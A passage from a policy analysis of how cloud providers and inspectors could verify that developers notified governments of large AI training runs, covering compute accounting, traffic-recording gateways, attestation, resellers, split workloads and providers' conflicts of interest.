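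A dishonest operator could also exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. Suppose it submits deliberately slow code for a job that needed only 50 days and claims the job took 60. A re-run would confirm that the job was genuine and the code was slow. On 200,000 chips, the ten hidden days come to 48 million chip-hours, enough for several runs at the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore list another research problem, which is to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

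Compute accounting also affects customers with nothing to notify. A confirmation check concerns a few customers with very large training runs, but accounting for 98 percent of a cloud would involve banks, laboratories and anyone else who rents AI chips. FlexHEG could limit the intrusion by letting a company that runs scientific simulations, for example, certify that it had done no AI work that month. Without such hardware, the provider would have to collect much more information about its customers than it needs for a receipt.

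Even complete accounts cover only the data centres that inspectors know about. Checks by cloud providers cannot find hidden data centres, and Baker and colleagues treat that search as a separate task.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to make a hidden run useless to the developer. A secret model has little value if its weights can't leave the building, so they propose recording everything that enters or leaves:

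1. All connections to the outside world pass through a gateway device.
2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
4. The operator stores the original data. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
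5. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output.

The inspector sees no customer data, and the operator can verify this because an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal carrying the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, but both still have to trust the secure facility, and someone has to make sure the building has no other way to communicate.

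If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in every thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles.

The design has a serious leak because a language model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the variation could carry 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable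 would stop most of the leak, and some AI companies have begun to do this.

Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation processed about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre connection carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other researchers have built similar filters that work at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

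The design also assumes a data centre that mainly answers users' requests, so a cluster rented only for training would need a separate analysis. The design would help check a notice mainly by making compute accounting more credible. The hashes alone don't show how many operations a run used.

### What a provider could use now

| Method | What it can show | What others learn | Whom or what they must trust | Readiness |
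|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered chip-hours | The customer stayed within the notified capacity at this provider | "Within" or "above" | The provider | Usable now |
| Comparison of two compute estimates | The developer's figures are consistent | The authority sees the figures behind the estimates | The developer | Usable now |
| Partial re-running | The sampled steps took place as declared | Only the result, if the cluster is secure | The neutral cluster | Needs research |
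| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer carried out every declared step | Only that the claim is true | The cryptography | Early prototypes |
| Attestation on existing chips | Which software the chips loaded and, with extra records, which data | A certificate, or full logs if auditors check by hand | The chip maker and whoever can reach the machines | Usable for small jobs, needs research for frontier runs |
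| FlexHEG | The run used less than a stated number of operations | Only that statement | The enclosure, the guarantee processor and their makers | Needs new hardware |
| Traffic recording | Data leaving the site matches the declared work | Hashes and the results of checks | The secure facility and the guards on the building | Design and simulation only |

A provider could start with the chip-hour check and have an auditor test its meter. The receiving authority could then compare the provider's result with the developer's two estimates. This would expose a developer that reported only half the days it trained, but not one that understated how efficiently it used its chips.

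Inspectors could also visit data centres already to confirm how many chips a provider has and whether anyone has tampered with them, which would make both the meter and any attestation more believable. Providers with Blackwell systems could offer attestation to developers who want to prove more, starting with small training jobs while engineers work out how to combine records from a whole cluster.

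The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it technically feasible for providers to verify a notification before granting access to large-scale compute. Governments could therefore introduce this check without waiting for FlexHEG or a neutral cluster, as long as they didn't treat a verified notification as proof of the exact number of operations.

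## Which training runs would the check miss?

U.S. cloud providers can ask for a receipt only when they rent out the chips, so they would miss a run in a developer's own data centre or on a foreign company's cloud. They could also miss a run on their own chips if the developer rented through a reseller or an affiliated company, or divided the work among several providers.

### How much frontier training uses rented U.S. chips?

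Figures on overall data-centre capacity are only a rough guide. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that "hyperscale" operators such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 48 percent of the world's capacity (Broadband Breakfast, *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031*, 2026). Other businesses hold 32 percent on their own premises, and companies that rent out data-centre space hold 20 percent. These shares cover all computing, including email and payroll, and don't separate what the hyperscale companies rent out from what they use themselves.

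The research group Epoch AI counts only large AI sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the group found more than 60 in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Epoch estimates that all these sites together account for about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Neither that figure nor Synergy's shows what share of frontier training takes place on rented U.S. chips.

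The arrangements of individual developers are more informative:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic** did not control their own data centres or cloud platforms as of February 2026, according to a Bank for International Settlements bulletin summarised in Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026). They relied on long-term partnerships for computing power, so a check could cover their runs if those partners took part.
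- **Google** trains its Gemini models in its own data centres and also runs a cloud business, so it would be checking itself.
- **SpaceX**, which develops the Grok models, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* describes it as the largest data centre in the United States. When SpaceX trains there, no cloud provider is involved.
- **Alibaba** makes chips, runs a cloud and develops the Qwen models, as Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports.
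- **DeepSeek** has been training its next flagship model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, people familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times article's reporters.

Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented capacity made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. The estimated share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, among clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it estimated that rented capacity was more than a third of all Chinese compute. The Institute for Progress, a U.S. think tank, expected the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

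U.S. providers would probably see little of the training done at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. About 94 percent of the capacity that Epoch tracks at these sites is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. Two belong to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at a site in Batam, Indonesia, run by the American company Oracle.

### Developers that own their data centres

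A developer with its own chips may still have to notify a government, because Article 52 of the EU's AI Act applies whether the developer rents its chips or owns them. But no outside company is in a position to notice if it doesn't.

With a register of large data centres, governments would at least know where such a run could take place. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required owners of very large clusters to report them. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

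The drawback is that a government would learn the location and capacity of every large site, including those where no notifiable training takes place. If the register leaked, attackers could use it to choose a target, and competitors could estimate how large a model each owner was able to train. The register still wouldn't show what the owners were doing with their chips.

Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers should disclose their major sales. Those records could reveal sites missing from a register. Sellers often don't publish their sales, and The Decoder notes that Epoch had to build its January 2026 database of chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Sellers' own records would be more precise than such estimates, but would show a government how much each company was investing in AI, possibly long before it trained a model.

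Sale records also don't show who has a chip after it changes hands illegally. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies have built several large clusters in China with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Foreign cloud providers

The United States has no simple way to make a Malaysian cloud company check a European receipt. Malaysia could impose the same duty on its cloud companies, or the U.S. government could make the check a condition of buying American chips.

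The November 2026 export rule already puts pressure on foreign data centres through their suppliers, though for a different purpose. Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that they told neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. Sellers could also make a receipt check a condition of sale.

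If sellers enforced the check themselves, they would learn who a cloud company's customers were and how much each one rented. It would be less intrusive for an auditor to certify that the cloud company checks receipts, without giving the seller any customer names. This is a hypothetical example that no government has proposed.

### Resellers and the Shenzhen University case

In August 2024, Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to restricted American chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100. The purchase appeared in a March 2024 tender document, one of more than 50 from public Chinese databases that Reuters drew on. The document didn't specify the project.

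The United States banned exports of both chips to China, but renting them out over a network didn't break its rules at the time. The university dealt with an intermediary, Yunda Technology, and not with AWS directly. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable laws.

This purchase was far too small for a notification check to flag. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys about 5,600 H100-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is roughly 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. China also doesn't require notice of training runs, so the university would have had a receipt only if it had notified another authority. A separate rule requiring AWS to identify the people using its chips might have uncovered the purchase.

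In another tender from the same investigation, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about eight months at 40 percent utilisation. A company in Hefei fulfilled the tender, but Reuters couldn't determine which cloud provider, if any, the company used. If it used a U.S. provider, the order was large enough to prompt a question about notification, but the provider would have asked the Hefei company and might never have heard of the institute.

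Tender documents are imperfect evidence of what a buyer received. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes a vocational college in Fujian whose tender document described access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s for 85,000 yuan. AWS replied that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

Some later cases may not have involved a U.S. cloud company. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, published in November 2026, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close military ties, had signed five contracts with Chinese companies to rent computing on H200s and other Nvidia chips. If those companies own the chips, no U.S. provider can ask for a receipt.

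Where a U.S. provider supplies the chips, the remedy is to require resellers to collect receipts from their customers and pass them to the provider, much as the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required for reports of training runs. But the provider would then learn the names of the reseller's customers and could approach them directly. To prevent this, the reseller could hide the developer's name with a hash, as in the earlier receipt design, and show the name only to an auditor.

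### Affiliated companies

A corporate group may rent chips through several subsidiaries. If the provider treats each one as a separate customer, it may never ask about the group's combined use. The provider can solve this by identifying the ultimate parent and adding up the subsidiaries' orders. The November 2026 export rule already relies on similar ownership checks.

Ownership checks work less well when only a contract connects the customer to the company it is training a model for. After the rule came out, industry insiders said that Chinese AI companies were exploring access to American and European data centres through local companies without obvious ties to China, according to the Hindustan Times article. A provider could find no Chinese link in such a company's ownership records, so it would also have to ask who the customer was training the model for.

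Adding up orders by owner can also produce false alarms. An investment fund might control two unrelated developers, each training a model below the threshold. The provider would need to let the developers explain.

Customers have to disclose their corporate structure and sometimes the names of individual owners, which European law protects as personal data. For a receipt check, the provider could usually record only the parent company.

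### Work divided among providers

A developer can have good reasons to use several clouds, such as price or a shortage of chips. Suppose it trains one model with 4 million H100-hours at provider A, 3 million at provider B and 2 million at provider C. The total of 9 million hours is above the EU threshold, which is about 7 million hours at 40 percent utilisation, but each provider sees only an amount below it.

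Providers could calculate the total without showing each other their individual figures. The following illustration uses a standard cryptographic technique called secret sharing:

1. Each provider splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it. Provider A splits 4 into 10, −7 and 1. Provider B splits 3 into −5, 6 and 2. Provider C splits 2 into 8, −9 and 3.
2. Each provider gives the first number to A, the second to B and the third to C, keeping the one meant for itself.
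3. Each provider adds up the numbers it now holds and announces the result. A announces 13, B announces −10 and C announces 6.
4. The three results add up to 9, the customer's total in millions of chip-hours.

Provider A can still subtract its own 4 million from the total and learn that the customer used 5 million hours elsewhere, though not how those hours were split between B and C. With only two providers, each would learn the other's exact figure. A more complex protocol could reveal only whether the total was above 7 million.

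To add up a customer's hours, the providers in the pool have to identify the customer in the same way, and the total would still miss any hours bought from a provider outside the pool. The providers would have to run the calculation even for customers with nothing to notify, since they wouldn't know in advance whose total was large. Taking part could show a provider that its customer buys from a rival. A total above the threshold wouldn't prove a breach, because the customer may have trained several smaller models, so it should lead only to a question.

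### Who would check the provider?

A provider may have strong commercial reasons not to enforce the check against its largest customers. Amazon announced in November 2024 that its total investment in Anthropic would reach $8 billion. It also rents chips to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service, and develops competing models.

Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. The two companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. If it withheld chips from OpenAI over a missing receipt, it would lose rent and might reduce the value of its stake. But Microsoft would have an incentive to be stricter than the rules required with developers that compete with OpenAI.

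Smaller providers can depend even more heavily on one customer. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single technology company with a popular short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this customer is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A provider that dependent on one customer could hardly afford to turn it away.

Chip sellers can put pressure on providers, but they have commercial interests too. Nvidia told foreign cloud companies in the summer of 2026 that they had to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Nvidia stated this condition verbally, through its sales staff and regional managers, so an outsider would have trouble verifying it.

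Government agencies can also hesitate to investigate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export bureau. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the affair became public.

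These conflicts of interest are another reason for the receiving authority to choose the auditor. The auditor should start with the files of customers in which the provider holds a stake, because there are few of those files and the provider has the most to gain from overlooking a missing receipt in them.

### How the gaps combine

The check catches an unnotified run only if the developer uses a participating provider and that provider notices the missing receipt. If 60 percent of relevant runs use participating providers, and the check catches 90 percent of the unnotified ones there, it catches:

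0.60 × 0.90 = 54 percent

If, for illustration, participating providers host 60 percent of training runs and the check catches 90 percent of those, it would miss 46 percent of all runs. Of those 46 points, 40 are runs at other sites and 6 are failures by participating providers. Perfect enforcement at the same providers would raise the share caught from 54 to 60 percent, while extending participation to 80 percent of runs would raise it to 72 percent.

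The calculation assumes that developers who don't notify governments use participating providers as often as other developers. That is optimistic, because a developer that wants to hide a run has a reason to train elsewhere. If only 30 percent of unnotified runs used participating providers, the check would catch 27 percent of all unnotified runs, even if 60 percent of runs overall used those providers.

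| Unnotified runs at participating providers | Check catches 70% there | Check catches 90% there | Check catches 100% there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 27% | 30% |
| 60% | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% | 80% |

A low percentage matters less if the missed runs are easy to find by other means. Colossus 2 is outside the check, but its owner and location are public, so a regulator can ask SpaceX what it is training. A run on smuggled chips counts the same in the calculation but is much harder to find.

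### Do strict rules drive customers away?

The November 2026 export rule provides some early evidence on whether U.S. rules push customers towards other suppliers. But customers have much more reason to avoid the export rule, because it restricts access to chips, while a receipt check would only require proof of a filing. Most of the evidence also comes from unnamed sources in the rule's first few weeks.

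At least one U.S. provider gave up a very large customer. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after U.S. officials expressed concern. The cancellation came before the rule was published, so the rule wasn't the immediate cause. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and Oracle can no longer ask Tencent about any such run.

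Foreign suppliers came under pressure too. Bankers began reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was going to supply computing to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad, Chan reports. Some chip sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, according to Singh.

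These customers have few alternatives. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Its large site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for V5 is weak evidence that the rule led anyone to switch, since the company was already training the model when the rule came out.

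Some companies had tried to move to their own data centres, where no cloud provider would be checking them. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences for 1.12 million H200 chips for their sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the export bureau returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply.

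The rule could also send some customers towards U.S. providers, because it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will start renting in Virginia, though it expects the bureau to clarify the point. If Chinese developers did this, U.S. providers could ask for receipts for more of their runs. But if they rented through local companies that hid the connection, the provider might not know which developer to ask about.

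A receipt check alone would probably drive away few customers other than those without a receipt, because moving a 60,000-chip run to another cloud is expensive. In the example, if a third of the unnotified runs at participating providers moved to other suppliers, those providers' share of all unnotified runs would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and the check would catch 36 percent of the total instead of 54.

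U.S. policy could bring more foreign training onto American clouds. In one Rhodium Group scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing through the big U.S. cloud providers. Those providers would then see more Chinese training, but the ratio of U.S. to Chinese installed computing power would fall from a peak of seven in 2027 to between three and five by 2030. In another scenario, the government strictly enforces its controls. The ratio would then reach twelve in 2027, and Chinese developers would do more of their training where no U.S. provider could ask for a receipt. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.
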